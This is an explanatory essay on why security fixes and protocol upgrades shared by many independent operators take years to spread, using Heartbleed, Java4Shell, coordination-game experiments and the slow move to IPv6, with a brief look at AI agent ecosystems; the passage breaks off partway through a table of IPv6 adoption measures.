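# Why failures shared by many independent operators are hard to reverse, and what that means for AI agent ecosystems

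## What does it take to undo a failure that many operators share?

A shared fault is one that is present in, or produced by, systems run by many separate organisations. Such faults are common because software makers rarely write all their own code. A bank's website, a hospital's booking system and a home router may all contain the same open-source library and follow the same rules for exchanging data, so a defect in the library or a gap in the rules affects all of them. A programmer may be able to write the correction in an afternoon, but getting it into every affected system can take years or decades because nobody has the access or the authority to do it for everyone.

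Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, is an unusually well-measured example. Many web servers use OpenSSL to encrypt their connections with visitors. To check that the other end of a connection is still there, either side can send a short message and state its length, and the other side sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive the rest from the server's memory, where there might be passwords and private encryption keys. The fix was to discard any request whose stated length exceeds its actual length.

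Neel Mehta, who worked on security at Google, found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL on 21 March 2014, and Google patched its own servers the same day. Google told the OpenSSL developers on 1 April, and they released a corrected version on 7 April. *The Matter of Heartbleed* estimates, from scans of random samples of the Internet's addresses, that about 2.0 million web servers were still vulnerable two days later. Neither Google nor the OpenSSL developers could install the correction on those servers.

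An operator is an organisation or person who runs a system and decides when to change it. A vendor is an organisation that makes a component operators run. Google operated its own servers. The OpenSSL project was a vendor, as were the makers of the printers, firewalls and security cameras that contained OpenSSL.

A gatekeeper is a party that many others must go through and that can refuse those who have not adopted a fix. An app store is a gatekeeper when it rejects apps built with an outdated library. Heartbleed had no such gatekeeper, since browsers kept connecting to vulnerable servers.

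The long tail is the many small or unmaintained systems that adopt a fix last or never. The hundred most popular websites had all patched within 48 hours of the announcement. Among the million most popular, Durumeric and colleagues found that 11.5% of encrypted sites were vulnerable on 9 April and 3.1% on 4 June. The share fell mostly in the first two weeks and very little after that.

### Who has to act at each step

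A repair has six steps, and the number of owners changes who must take them.

| Step | One firm owns every copy | Thousands of operators own the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | The firm's staff | A finder and the vendor, then each operator, who must work out whether its own systems have the fault |
| Trace its cause | The firm's engineers | The vendor, often with the finder's help |
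| Agree on a fix | The firm's managers | The vendor, if the fault is in one product; every vendor that follows the rule, if the fault is in a common rule |
| Build it | The firm's engineers | The component's vendor, then each vendor that ships the component inside its own product |
| Deploy it | The firm's engineers | Every operator, separately |
| Retire the old version | The firm, by switching it off | Vendors can end support, but each operator has to switch off its own copy |

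CERT/CC, a centre that helps the finders of security flaws work with vendors, divides the work in a similar way. In its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, finders, vendors and coordinators share the early phases, and only the "deployer", its word for the operator, acts at deployment. One company can be both vendor and deployer, and CERT/CC gives a cloud provider as an example.

A flaw in GitLab, a platform on which programmers store and test code, put the two columns of the table side by side in October 2026. The company runs one copy itself, at GitLab.com, and other organisations run copies on their own servers. When GitLab released the fix on 12 October, GitLab.com was already running it, according to Help Net Security's *GitLab admins urged to patch critical RCE flaw (CVE-2026-97229)* (2026), while the owners of the other copies had to upgrade for themselves. The flaw had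 the highest possible severity score. Three weeks later attackers were exploiting it, and more than 1,000 servers exposed to the Internet still lacked the fix, in a count by the monitoring group Shadowserver that Bleeping Computer published and Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* page reproduces. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered federal agencies to secure their servers within days. Private owners were under no such order. (The count comes without a total, so it cannot show what share of owners had upgraded by then.)

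Operators who know about a flaw can still fail to notice some of the machines that have it. Three weeks after the Heartbleed announcement, Durumeric and colleagues randomly split the contacts for networks that still had vulnerable servers into two groups, and wrote to one group nine days before the other. After eight days, 39.5% of the contacts in the first group had patched at least one server, compared with 26.8% of those not yet contacted. Yet the operators probably already knew about Heartbleed. All 17 who answered a follow-up survey, a very small sample, had known about the flaw and had already done some patching. When asked why vulnerable servers remained, they mostly said that they had no direct control over those machines or that their own scans had missed them.

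The building step can involve a chain of vendors. In November 2026 the security firm Calif disclosed Java4Shell, a flaw in OpenJDK, the open-source code from which most versions of the Java programming platform derive. OpenJDK's maintainers published a fix, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps* lists ten affected Java distributions, each with its own release schedule. Two days after the disclosure, GitLab's *Java4Shell* (2026) listed fixed versions from Amazon, Microsoft and several others. Red Hat's Linux packages had no fix yet, and Debian had one only in its development branch. One older release of Alpine Linux would not get one, because support for its Java packages had ended. An operator who depended on any of those packages could be willing to upgrade and still have no fixed version to install.

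How long it takes to deploy a fix depends more on the number of separate decisions than on the number of machines. Two days after Heartbleed was announced, ten networks, nearly all of them belonging to hosting companies or cloud providers, held more than half of the servers that were still vulnerable. When several of those companies patched on a single day in late April, the vulnerable share of all encrypted web servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6%. There was no comparable shortcut for embedded devices, which made up 56% of the vulnerable machines that Durumeric and colleagues counted on 24 April. The researchers judged that administrators probably had no way to install a fix on many of these devices at the time.

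Taking old software out of use is the last step, and it often never happens. In March 2026, Shadowserver (2026) counted over 511,000 running copies of IIS, Microsoft's web server software, in versions that Microsoft had retired. More than 227,000 of them were past even extended security updates. Microsoft could stop supplying fixes, but the owners kept the servers running.

### Three meanings of "everyone wants it fixed"

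People often say that everyone wants a lingering fault fixed. They may mean that everyone prefers the repaired state to the present one, that everyone would take on their share of the burden of repair, or that everyone agrees on which fix to adopt. A small invented example shows how easily one of these can be true without the others.

Suppose four banks send each other payment instructions in a format that criminals can forge. Two new formats, A and B, would each stop the forgeries, but they are incompatible, and any bank that stays on the old format exposes all four to forgeries. Each bank therefore gains, say, 10 million if all four move to the same new format, and nothing otherwise. The banks have different equipment, so their switching costs differ.

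| Bank | Gain if all four adopt the same format | Cost of format A | Cost of format B |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| South | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| East | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| West | 10 | 15 | 15 |

All four banks would prefer to be rid of forgeries, but West would have to spend 15 to gain 10, so it declines, and without West nobody gains anything. The group as a whole would still benefit, since format A costs the four banks 29 in total and brings them 40. North, South and East could cover West's shortfall of 5 and come out ahead, but they would first have to agree on a format. North and South want A, while East wants B. Either format would leave each of these three better off than today, but each prefers the one that is cheaper for it. If West's cost fell to 4, every bank would be willing to pay for either format, but they would still disagree about which to choose. Even after they agreed,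 a bank that switched early would gain nothing until the last one switched, so each would have a reason to wait.

Operators had no argument over how to fix Heartbleed, because one project published the patch, but not all of them completed the repair. An attacker might already have copied a server's private key, so a careful operator had to patch, create a new key, obtain a new certificate (the file that vouches for a website's key) and have the old certificate revoked. Within a month, 73% of the servers found vulnerable on 9 April had been patched, but only about 10% of the vulnerable popular sites had replaced their certificates. Of the sites that did replace them, 14% kept the same private key and so gained no protection. Durumeric and colleagues suspect that the risk of a stolen key seemed too vague to justify the work. Revocation also affected other parties, because browsers and other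 programs have to download the lists of revoked certificates. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, hesitated before revoking its customers' certificates and estimated the cost of distributing the longer list at about $400,000 a month.

### What "hard to reverse" means

A shared fault is hard to reverse when a fix exists and operators have the means to apply it, but the old state still lasts for years. This definition excludes faults nobody knows how to repair and damage that no repair can undo, such as the theft of a password. A shared fault can be hard to reverse even when each machine is easy to fix. An operator who could not yet upgrade Java in November 2026 could switch off the faulty code with one setting and a restart, which made decoding slightly slower. Yet Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026) reports that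 Calif's chief executive, Thai Duong, warned that unpatched systems would stay at risk for another five to ten years. Calif had found the flaw in about an hour with the help of an AI coding agent, and spent less than $200 on AI in total, including the development of a first working attack.

Duong's figure is a forecast by the head of the firm that found the flaw, and the firm has some interest in making its discovery sound serious. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), which had no such interest, reached a similar view of an earlier flaw in Log4j, a logging component inside thousands of other software packages. It called the flaw an "endemic vulnerability" that would remain in some systems for perhaps a decade or longer. Heartbleed is old enough that its persistence has been measured. *Roughly 200,000 Devices still affected by the Heartbleed vulnerability* (Paganini, 2017)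 reports that Shodan, a search engine for Internet-connected devices, found 238,000 vulnerable systems in November 2015 and still found about 200,000 in January 2017, when the fix had been free to download for almost three years.

Heartbleed was an easy case in one respect, because an operator who patched protected its own server at once, whatever anyone else did. Changes to the Internet's common rules often don't work this way. *On incremental deployability* (Avramopoulos, 2018) points out that no authority shapes the Internet's architecture, and that what a party gains by adopting a new technology depends on what the others choose. It contrasts the quick succession of mobile network generations with the Internet's core protocols, which have proved hard to change despite repeated attempts.

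Operators have been slow to adopt replacements or safeguards for two of those core protocols. The IPv4 addressing scheme has room for only about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers specified its successor, IPv6, in the 1990s, and operators are still moving to it.

Networks on the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to each other which addresses they can reach. BGP alone doesn't let a network check whether an announcement is true. Cryptographic checks exist, but only some networks apply them.

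The Y2K bug came from programs that stored the year as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Organisations around the world repaired or replaced most of their critical systems before 1 January 2000, a deadline that none of them could postpone.

AI agents are a much newer population of separately run systems. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, and carries them out through software tools. Many agents connect to tools and data sources through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The company that trains the model, the programmer who writes the tool connection and the business that runs the agent are often different parties. A fault in a popular model, a widely copied tool connection or MCP itself can therefore appear in many operators' agents at once.

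## Why might no one move when everyone wants the fix?

An operator has reason to adopt a fix when the gain from adopting exceeds the cost. The gain has two parts. The stand-alone benefit is what the operator gains even if nobody else adopts. The network benefit is what it gains only because others have adopted too. An operator therefore adopts when

s + b(k) > c

where s is the stand-alone benefit, k is the number of other operators that have adopted, b(k) is the network benefit at that number, and c is the cost. The cost covers equipment, staff time and the risk of breaking something that works.

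Suppose each of a hundred operators faces a cost of 3 to adopt a fix. Whether they adopt it depends on where the benefit comes from, as three hypothetical examples show.

| Repair | Stand-alone benefit | Network benefit | When an operator adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch that protects the machine it runs on | 5 | None | At once |
| A safer way to send messages, alongside the old one | 1 | 0.1 for each other adopter | Once more than 20 others have adopted |
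| A format that helps nobody until all use it | 0 | 10 if all 99 others adopt, otherwise nothing | Only if it expects all 99 others to adopt |

The Heartbleed patch resembles the top row, and the four banks' payment format resembles the bottom one.

Few real repairs are that strict during deployment, but many come close at the last step. An operator can often add a new format while still accepting the old one, but it can't drop the old one until every partner it needs has switched.

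### How small doubts add up

Operators usually have to decide before they know what the others will do. In the bottom row, the fix costs 3 and brings 10 if everyone adopts it. An operator that moves can expect to gain 10 multiplied by the chance that all the others move, so moving is worthwhile only if that chance is above 30%. Suppose each of the others is 95% likely to move and they decide independently.

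| Number of other operators | Chance that all of them move | Expected benefit of moving, at a cost of 3 | Confidence needed in each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 30% |
| 19 | 0.38 | 3.8 | 94% |
| 99 | 0.006 | 0.06 | 98.8% |

With 19 others, a willing operator has only just enough reason to go ahead. With 99 others, it would spend 3 for an expected return of 0.06, so it waits, even though it wants the fix and believes that nearly everyone else does too. The other operators can make the same calculation, and once they do, each becomes less than 95% likely to move, which makes waiting even more sensible.

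The result depends heavily on the assumption that operators decide independently. If all hundred base their decisions on one event, such as a deadline they all believe in, they will tend to decide the same way. The chance that all of them move could then be close to 95%, however many there are.

### Waiting for others and living off others

Parties face an assurance problem when each would adopt the fix if it were confident that enough others would too. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter prefers to hunt the stag if he trusts the others to take part, and otherwise goes after rabbits. Everyone hunting the stag and everyone hunting rabbits are both equilibria, which means that nobody can do better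 by changing course alone.

Free riding, a different problem, means benefiting from others' repairs without making one's own. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, give vaccination as an example. A person has no reason to get a flu vaccine if everyone else has had one, because there is no danger of catching flu, but has a strong reason if hardly anyone has. So even among identical people, some will get vaccinated and others won't.

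In a stag hunt, b(k) grows as more operators adopt the fix, so news of others' progress makes an operator keener to adopt it, whereas news that others have been vaccinated makes a person less keen to get vaccinated. Other repairs benefit almost entirely other people. The owner of a hijacked security camera that floods a distant website with traffic loses little from the attack and would gain little by stopping it, and that gain doesn't change when other owners clean up their cameras.

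Assurance problems and free-rider problems therefore need different remedies. Credible news that the others will act can solve an assurance problem without payments or penalties, because each party then wants to act as well. A free rider who hears the same news still prefers not to contribute.

### Two firms exposed to each other

One firm's lax security often puts another firm at risk. Kunreuther and Heal's model starts with two airlines deciding whether to screen baggage for bombs. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of loading a bomb, which would cause a loss of 1,000. It also has a 20% chance of passing a bomb on to the other airline, whose screening doesn't cover transferred bags. Screening costs 95. The probabilities are far too high for real air travel, but they keep the arithmetic simple. Each airline's expected cost is as follows.

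| | Airline 2 screens | Airline 2 does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline 1 screens** | 95 each | Airline 1: 295. Airline 2: 100 |
| **Airline 1 does not screen** | Airline 1: 100. Airline 2: 295 | 280 each |

If Airline 2 screens, Airline 1 saves 5 by screening too. If Airline 2 doesn't screen, Airline 1 saves 15 by not screening either. So there are two equilibria, one where both airlines screen and each pays 95, and one where neither screens and each expects to lose 280.

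Screening is worth less to an airline when the other airline is careless. An airline operating alone would avoid an expected loss of 100 by screening. Alongside a careless airline it avoids only 80, because in a fifth of the cases where its screening would have stopped a bomb, a transferred bag would have destroyed the plane anyway, and the model counts no further loss from a second bomb. The stand-alone benefit is 80, and the network benefit, which depends on the other airline screening too, is 20. Screening costs 95, so neither airline wants to start, though each would screen if the other did.

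The same two airlines can face a different problem if the cost changes. The middle row below is Kunreuther and Heal's example, and the other two rows apply their formulas to other costs.

| Cost of screening | Best choice if the other airline screens | Best choice if it doesn't | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Screen | Screen | Both screen |
| 95 | Screen | Don't screen | Both screen, or neither does |
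| 150 | Don't screen | Don't screen | Neither screens |

At a cost of 150, both airlines would still be better off if both screened, since 150 is less than 280. But each would do even better by leaving the screening to the other, so neither could believe the other's promise to screen unless there were a penalty for breaking it. At a cost of either 95 or 150, outsiders would see two airlines that say they want safer flights but don't screen. They would need to know the costs to tell whether reassurance would be enough.

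Firms can have even less incentive to go first in computer networks than in baggage security. A bomb in a suitcase reaches one plane, while an intruder on one machine may be able to reach every other machine on the network. With the same numbers and ten firms, none of which has invested, the stand-alone benefit of protection is about 82 in the baggage model and about 13 in Kunreuther and Heal's computer model. With twenty firms, the benefit in the computer model drops to 1.4. The benefit to a firm whose neighbours have all invested remains 100. The stand-alone benefit approaches zero as the network grows, so in a large enough network no firm would pay even a small cost to go first.

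That is an extreme case, because in this model protection does nothing against an attacker who comes from an unprotected machine. Many real defences, including the Heartbleed patch, do stop or slow such an attack, so they benefit a lone adopter much more than the model predicts.

In the two-airline example, one early adopter can also change the outcome. Paying Airline 1 slightly more than 15 to screen would make screening its cheaper choice even if Airline 2 did nothing. Airline 2 would then want to screen at its own expense. Heal and Kunreuther's *Supermodularity and Tipping* (2006) studies this kind of tipping from one equilibrium to another and applies it to computer security, among other fields.

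Tipping also explains why an upgrade can stall partway. In the example of the hundred operators and the safer way to send messages, suppose adoption costs 0.5 for ten operators, 1.9 for another ten, and 3 for the remaining eighty. The first ten adopt at once, because the stand-alone benefit of 1 exceeds their cost. The next ten would now gain 2, so they follow. The other eighty would then each gain 3, which only equals their cost, so adoption stops at 20%. If one of them adopted anyway, the gain for the others would rise to 3.1 and they would all follow. An observer therefore can't infer from a low adoption rate how much help the remaining operators need.

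### What people do in the laboratory

Both equilibria are possible on paper, so economists have run experiments to see which one people end up in. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, used a weak-link game, in which the group's result depends on its least active member. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose a whole number from 1 to 7, without talking to each other, and then learned the lowest number anyone had chosen. Each student's pay for the round was

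$0.20 × the lowest number in the group − $0.10 × the student's own number + $0.60.

If everyone chose 7, each student earned $1.30. But a student who chose 7 earned only $0.10 if someone else chose 1, while a student who chose 1 earned $0.70 whatever the others chose.

Seven groups of students played ten rounds. By the tenth round, the lowest number chosen in every group was 1, and 72% of the students were choosing it. They had no conflict of interest, since each student would have earned the most if the whole group had chosen 7.

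The students apparently understood this. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes a further stage in which some of the groups played without the charge for choosing high numbers. 84% chose 7 straight away, and 96% did so by the fifth round. When the experimenters brought the charge back, 84% of the students were choosing 1 within five rounds. Several rounds of near-perfect coordination hadn't given them enough confidence to take the risk again, perhaps because choosing 7 for free doesn't show whether someone would still choose it with the charge.

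Pairs did much better, especially when partners stayed the same. Some of the same students later played in pairs with the original payoffs, and 90% of those who kept the same partner reached 7 within seven rounds. Among those whose partner changed every round, choices showed no clear trend.

Much of the difference arises because a student in a larger group needs more confidence in each of the others. Suppose a student expects each of the others to choose either 1 or 7. Choosing 7 instead of 1 gains the student $0.60 if all the others choose 7 and loses $0.60 if any of them chooses 1, so the student needs an even chance that they will all choose 7. That requires 50% confidence in the other person in a pair, but about 95% confidence in each of the 15 others in a group of 16.

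Crawford explains how play changes over time, using a simplified stag hunt in which players choose high or low effort and gradually switch to whichever is more rewarding. If a large population plays in random pairs, high effort prevails as long as more than half the players start with it. If the whole population plays one game together, a single low-effort player is enough to start the others switching to low effort.

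### Getting out of a bad equilibrium

Operators with an old shared fault are already in the bad equilibrium, so experiments that begin there are more relevant to them. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, put people in groups of four and described each group as a firm. In every round, each "employee" chose to spend 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours on a task, and earned

200 − 5 × own hours + B × the lowest hours in the group,

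where B was a bonus rate that the experimenters set. The points converted into cash, and after each round the players saw all four choices, without names.

B was 6 for the first ten rounds. A player who moved from 0 to 10 hours lost 50 points for certain and gained 60 only if all the others moved too, for a net gain of 10. Moving was therefore worth trying only for a player who was about 94% confident that each of the other three would move. By the tenth round, 45 of the 58 groups had at least one player choosing zero hours.

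Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus rate to 8, 10 or 14 in most of the groups. Of the 38 groups that were stuck at zero and got an increase, 15 had all four members choosing 40 hours ten rounds later, and 11 still had at least one member choosing zero. The other 12 were in between. In the groups whose bonus rate stayed at 6, an announcement and a fresh start brought no lasting improvement.

A bigger rise didn't help more. At a rate of 14, a player needed to be only about 71% confident that each of the others would move, compared with about 86% at a rate of 8. But 7 of 24 stuck groups reached the top after the rise to 14, compared with 8 of 14 after the two smaller rises. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the rise worked mainly as a signal to move together. Everyone knew that everyone else had seen it, and nearly everyone responded by working more hours, whatever its size. There were too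 few groups to show that a smaller rise is better, and the researchers could only guess why the largest did worst.

They also cut the bonus rate from 14 back to 6 in ten groups to test whether the improvement would last. Eight of these groups had a lowest choice above zero at that point. Four of the eight kept that level or soon returned to it, and the other four fell to a lower one. The large groups did worse when their charge came back. Brandts and Cooper's groups were smaller, and their members could see who was still making an effort even when one person slipped. In related work, the two researchers found that groups were much less likely to recover when players saw only the lowest choice.

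A signal is weaker without a change in payoffs. *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure* (Dong, Montero and Possajennikov, 2015) kept the payoffs of the low-bonus game and added a leader, who either suggested a number of hours or publicly chose first. Neither kind of leader got groups out of the bad equilibrium for long. Even among groups that had a leader from the start, only about 30% to 40% avoided falling into it.

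A sizable minority of the followers chose zero whatever the leader did. One such follower was enough to make everyone else's effort worthless, and the leaders would not have earned more by choosing higher numbers. An operator that upgrades early and publicly may be in a similar position. The other operators no longer doubt that it will upgrade, but they still have to worry about one another.

### How far the laboratory results carry over

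In *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann review the experiments and conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both inside and outside the laboratory, although some economists were describing it as common by the early 2000s. They argue that the early studies combined several conditions that make coordination hard, and that later studies showed groups do better when researchers relax almost any of them.

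In games with the same payoff tables as the 1990 experiment, players who could first send a simple message about what they intended to choose often settled quickly on the best outcome. Groups also do better when they play more rounds with less at stake in each, when they can move in smaller steps, and when they start small and admit new members who know the group's history. When Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) auctioned the right to take part, coordination failure disappeared. A person who pays a high price to play presumably expects the group to do well, and the other players can work that out.

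Devetag and Ortmann argue that most of these changes make the laboratory more like real life, where people talk, watch each other and meet again. This is a strong point, because operators have industry meetings, contracts and mailing lists, and they can scan the Internet to see who has upgraded. They also have years rather than minutes to coordinate. A hosting company can move thousands of customers in one day, which can't happen in an experiment where each person makes one choice. And few real repairs depend entirely on the least active operator, so early adopters can often benefit from each other while they wait for the rest.

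However, laboratory groups have advantages that operators lack. Every player knows the payoffs and the number of players, has the same costs as the others, and makes a choice in every round. A player who guesses wrong loses a few cents and can change course a minute later, while an operator that replaces its equipment too early can't get the money back. Laboratory players also know that they are playing, whereas the owner of a forgotten machine doesn't know there is a decision to make, so discussion wouldn't persuade them to patch it.

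Devetag and Ortmann themselves note that researchers in this field had paid little attention to whether their results hold outside the laboratory. Their optimism seems best suited to a few dozen large operators that know each other and deal with each other every week. It is less convincing for thousands of operators with a long tail, where messages don't reach everyone and some owners have no means of responding. (The players in these experiments were also all human, and AI agents may behave differently.)

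### Starting a stag hunt on purpose

In *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (2016), Avramopoulos argues that the Internet's core has barely changed because its operators are stuck in the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt, and gives secure routing as one example. Engineers usually respond by looking for incrementally deployable designs, which leave early adopters better off even while most others keep the old technology. In the adoption rule, they try to make s + b(0) larger than c. Avramopoulos doubts that better hardware and software alone can achieve this for fundamental changes, so he proposes two institutions meant to change operators' expectations instead.

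One remedy is an outside insurer that covers the cost of adopting the fix if others don't adopt it. In the example of the hundred operators, each pays 3 to adopt and gets 10 only if all of them do. If the insurer promises to refund the 3 to every adopter when anyone holds out, an operator that adopts gains 7 if everyone else does too and loses nothing otherwise, so a willing operator has no reason to wait. The insurer pays nothing if all hundred adopt.

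The long tail makes this promise expensive. If each of the hundred operators has a 1% chance of failing to adopt, perhaps because it overlooks a machine, there is a 63% chance that at least one will fail. The insurer would then owe up to 297. It could limit its risk by promising refunds only if fewer than, say, 90 operators adopt, but that would reassure operators only if the fix is already worthwhile when 90 adopt it.

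Avramopoulos also proposes an election in which operators can make voluntary commitments that someone then enforces. In a simple version, operators pledge to adopt the fix, but the pledge binds them only once enough others have signed, so signing carries little risk. In his later work on incremental deployability, Avramopoulos argues that being able to commit can lead to the better outcome even if no operator actually commits. But someone must still be able to enforce the pledges, and the Internet has no central authority to do it.

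He supports both proposals with mathematical analysis that assumes the operators are in a stag hunt. Neither the refund nor the conditional pledge would persuade an operator that loses by adopting the repair even when everyone adopts it. Persuading that operator would take a payment it can keep after the repair succeeds, or a penalty for not adopting.

Governments could impose such a penalty. In the two-airline example, a fine of slightly more than 15 for not screening would lead both airlines to screen, so neither would ever have to pay it. But Avramopoulos is sceptical of regulation for Internet upgrades. Engineers would have to convince lawmakers in every country with a large Internet presence, and those lawmakers would face a harder coordination problem. Some countries would enforce the rules better than others, and the process would start again with each new technology.

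Kunreuther and Heal describe a way to get airlines to screen all bags without a new law. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which many airlines belong to, could require its members to screen every bag and to refuse transfers from airlines that don't. An airline that didn't screen would then lose business immediately, whatever it expected the others to do. IATA's members already refused to honour some non-members' tickets, so the threat would have been credible. In the end, the US Congress made screening compulsory after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

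## Why has the move to IPv6 taken thirty years?

IPv4 addresses are 32 bits long, which limits their number to about 4.3 billion. The Internet's designers meant every connected device to have its own address, so that any device could send data to any other. By 1990 the Internet was doubling in size every year, and engineers expected one widely used class of addresses to run out in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's standards, delayed the shortage by allowing address blocks of many different sizes, so that fewer addresses went to waste. By 1994 it had also chosen a lasting fix, IPv6, whose addresses are 128 bits long. This history comes from *The IPv6 transition* (2024) by Geoff Huston, chief scientist of APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region.

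To minimize disruption, the engineers who designed IPv6 changed little from IPv4 besides lengthening the addresses, so operators had little else to gain from switching. Early adopters had to pay for the change immediately, though the address shortage it would relieve was still years away. Huston (2025) recalls in *What's going on with IPv6?* that nobody in the early 1990s could imagine the move taking more than five years, but he estimates that on the present trend it will take about fifty in total.

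### Why early adopters still need IPv4

Every packet of data carries the addresses of its sender and its destination. Suppose a laptop with only an IPv6 address tries to open a website whose server has only an IPv4 address.

1. The laptop looks up the site's name and receives a 32-bit IPv4 address.
2. It can't send an IPv4 packet there, because it has no IPv4 address of its own to put in the sender's field.
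3. It can't send an IPv6 packet either, because the server has no IPv6 address and no software that could read the packet.
4. Even if a machine in between passed the request on, the server could reply only to a 32-bit address, and the laptop's 128-bit address doesn't fit in the field.

Any successor with longer addresses would have run into the same obstacle. An adopter can get around it by running both protocols side by side (dual stack), or by giving its own machines only IPv6 addresses and putting a translator at the edge of its network to convert packets between the two. The translator needs public IPv4 addresses to receive replies. Either way, the adopter still needs scarce IPv4 addresses for as long as its users want to reach anything that has only IPv4.

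In a presentation for APNIC (2012), Huston describes two ways to move to IPv6. All operators could drop IPv4 on the same agreed date, called a flag day, but nobody had the authority to impose one on the whole Internet. Or they could add IPv6 alongside IPv4 and switch IPv4 off later, provided they finished before IPv4 addresses ran out. Operators took the gradual route and started too late. The registries had never put a price on future scarcity, so operators got no warning from rising costs.

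For years each group also had reason to wait for the others. Programmers gained nothing by supporting IPv6 until operating systems did, the makers of operating systems gained nothing until Internet providers carried it, and providers had no programs or devices that would use it. The makers of the main operating systems moved first, but their users' machines were still surrounded by an IPv4 network. Engineers tried to connect these machines automatically by wrapping IPv6 packets inside IPv4 ones. One such method, 6to4, failed on 20% to 30% of connections, and another, Teredo, failed on about 40%. Users who tried IPv6 in those years could easily get worse service than those who didn't.

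The central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out in early 2011. A year later, only about 0.5% of users had IPv6.

### A fix that needed nobody else

The Internet kept growing despite the address shortage because operators could use network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share one public address. A home router gives each device a private address that works only inside the home network. When a laptop opens a website, the router replaces the laptop's private address with the shared public one, adds a port number to identify the connection, and records the private address and port number in a table. When the reply arrives, the router looks up the port number and forwards the packet to the laptop. Port numbers are 16 bits long, so each public address has about 65,000 of them. Many Internet providers now also run larger translators, called carrier-grade NAT, which make several households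 share an address.

NAT works well when the device behind it starts the connection, as a phone or a browser almost always does. It works badly when an outside machine tries to start one, because the NAT table has no entry showing which device should receive the packet. Most Internet traffic came to fit the first pattern. Huston (2026) estimates in *IP Addresses through 2025* that more than 30 billion devices now share about 3 billion public addresses.

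An operator could install NAT "without incurring external dependencies", in the words of Huston's article for APNIC, whereas the value of IPv6 depended on other networks and servers. NAT also reduced the benefit of moving to IPv6 later. Suppose the address shortage would cost an operator 10. IPv6 costs 6 and eliminates that loss, but only once everyone else has it too. NAT costs 3 and immediately eliminates 8 of the 10. Before installing NAT, the operator faces an assurance problem, because IPv6 is worth its cost only if others also move. Once it has paid for NAT, moving to IPv6 would save it only 2 more, so it has no reason to spend 6 even if it is certain that everyone else will move.

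In the example, a provider pays for NAT only once. A provider that has to keep buying bigger translators would also save the cost of those purchases by moving to IPv6, and for some providers that cost is large.

Organisations with spare IPv4 addresses can sell them, and the price rose from under $10 each before 2016 to between $45 and $60 at the end of 2021. By early January 2026 the average had fallen to about $22. Huston says the price fell because Amazon and other big cloud companies had bought what they needed, and because the spread of IPv6 had reduced demand. Devices that have both protocols generally prefer IPv6, so a dual-stack network needs fewer IPv4 addresses for its translators. Each operator that adopts IPv6 therefore makes it slightly cheaper for the others to stay on IPv4, which lets them free ride on its move.

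Some users still pay a noticeable amount for IPv4 addresses. Jacobs reports in *IPv6 traffic reaches parity with IPv4 for the first time* that in 2024 Amazon began charging its cloud customers half a cent an hour for each public IPv4 address. That comes to about $44 a year, twice the recent price of buying one.

### A new network and an old firm

The adoption rule can lead two operators to opposite decisions. India has about 0.03 IPv4 addresses per person, compared with 4.67 in the United States. A hypothetical new mobile network in India with 100 million customers would need about 3.1 million addresses, even with 32 customers sharing each one. At $22 each, the addresses would cost nearly $70 million, and the network would also have to buy the translators. Many of the services its customers use most, such as YouTube, already work over IPv6. If adopting IPv6 reduced the need for shared addresses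 by 60%, the network would save about $41 million on addresses alone. Adoption would cost it little because it has to buy equipment anyway, and 4G networks can carry both protocols at little extra expense.

A firm with 5,000 employees that received 65,536 IPv4 addresses in the Internet's early days has no shortage to relieve. The network benefit of IPv6 is also close to zero, because everything its staff need is still available over IPv4. To adopt IPv6, it would have to retrain staff, rewrite its firewall rules and maintain two protocols. It could sell 60,000 spare addresses for about $1.3 million, but it doesn't need IPv6 to free them, because it could put its staff behind NAT instead. A contributor to the AusNOG mailing list for Australian network operators (2026) similarly argued that businesses using private addresses and NAT don't have the problem IPv6 solves, so deployment is mainly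 in home and mobile networks, where NAT is expensive or private addresses are inadequate.

The mobile network must keep its translators for as long as firms like this one offer services only over IPv4, and the network, not the firm, pays for them.

Reliance Jio, an Indian mobile operator, was in roughly the position of the new network. Huston credits its deployment with much of the sharp worldwide rise in IPv6 in 2017 and with prompting India's other large providers to follow. They may have followed because Jio had shown that the technology worked at that scale. According to a message on the RIPE mailing list, a forum for European operators, all of India's mobile networks moved to IPv6-only service with translation once Jio showed it could be done.

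### How far adoption had got by 2026

On 28 March 2026, the share of users reaching Google's services over IPv6 passed half for the first time, at 50.10%, according to Ford's *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*. It then fell back to between 45% and 50%. Other measures are lower. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives 42% of the world's users, and *Je li napokon IPv6 preuzeo dominaciju na internetu?*, from the Croatian technology publication Bug, reports 40.1% of requests to websites that use Cloudflare. *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* (Thottungal Valapu and Heidemann, 2026) compares Google's figure with the 8% at AMS-IX, an exchange in Amsterdam where networks pass traffic to each other.

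| Measure | What it counts | IPv6 share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Users who reach Google's own services over IPv6 | 50.1% at its peak |
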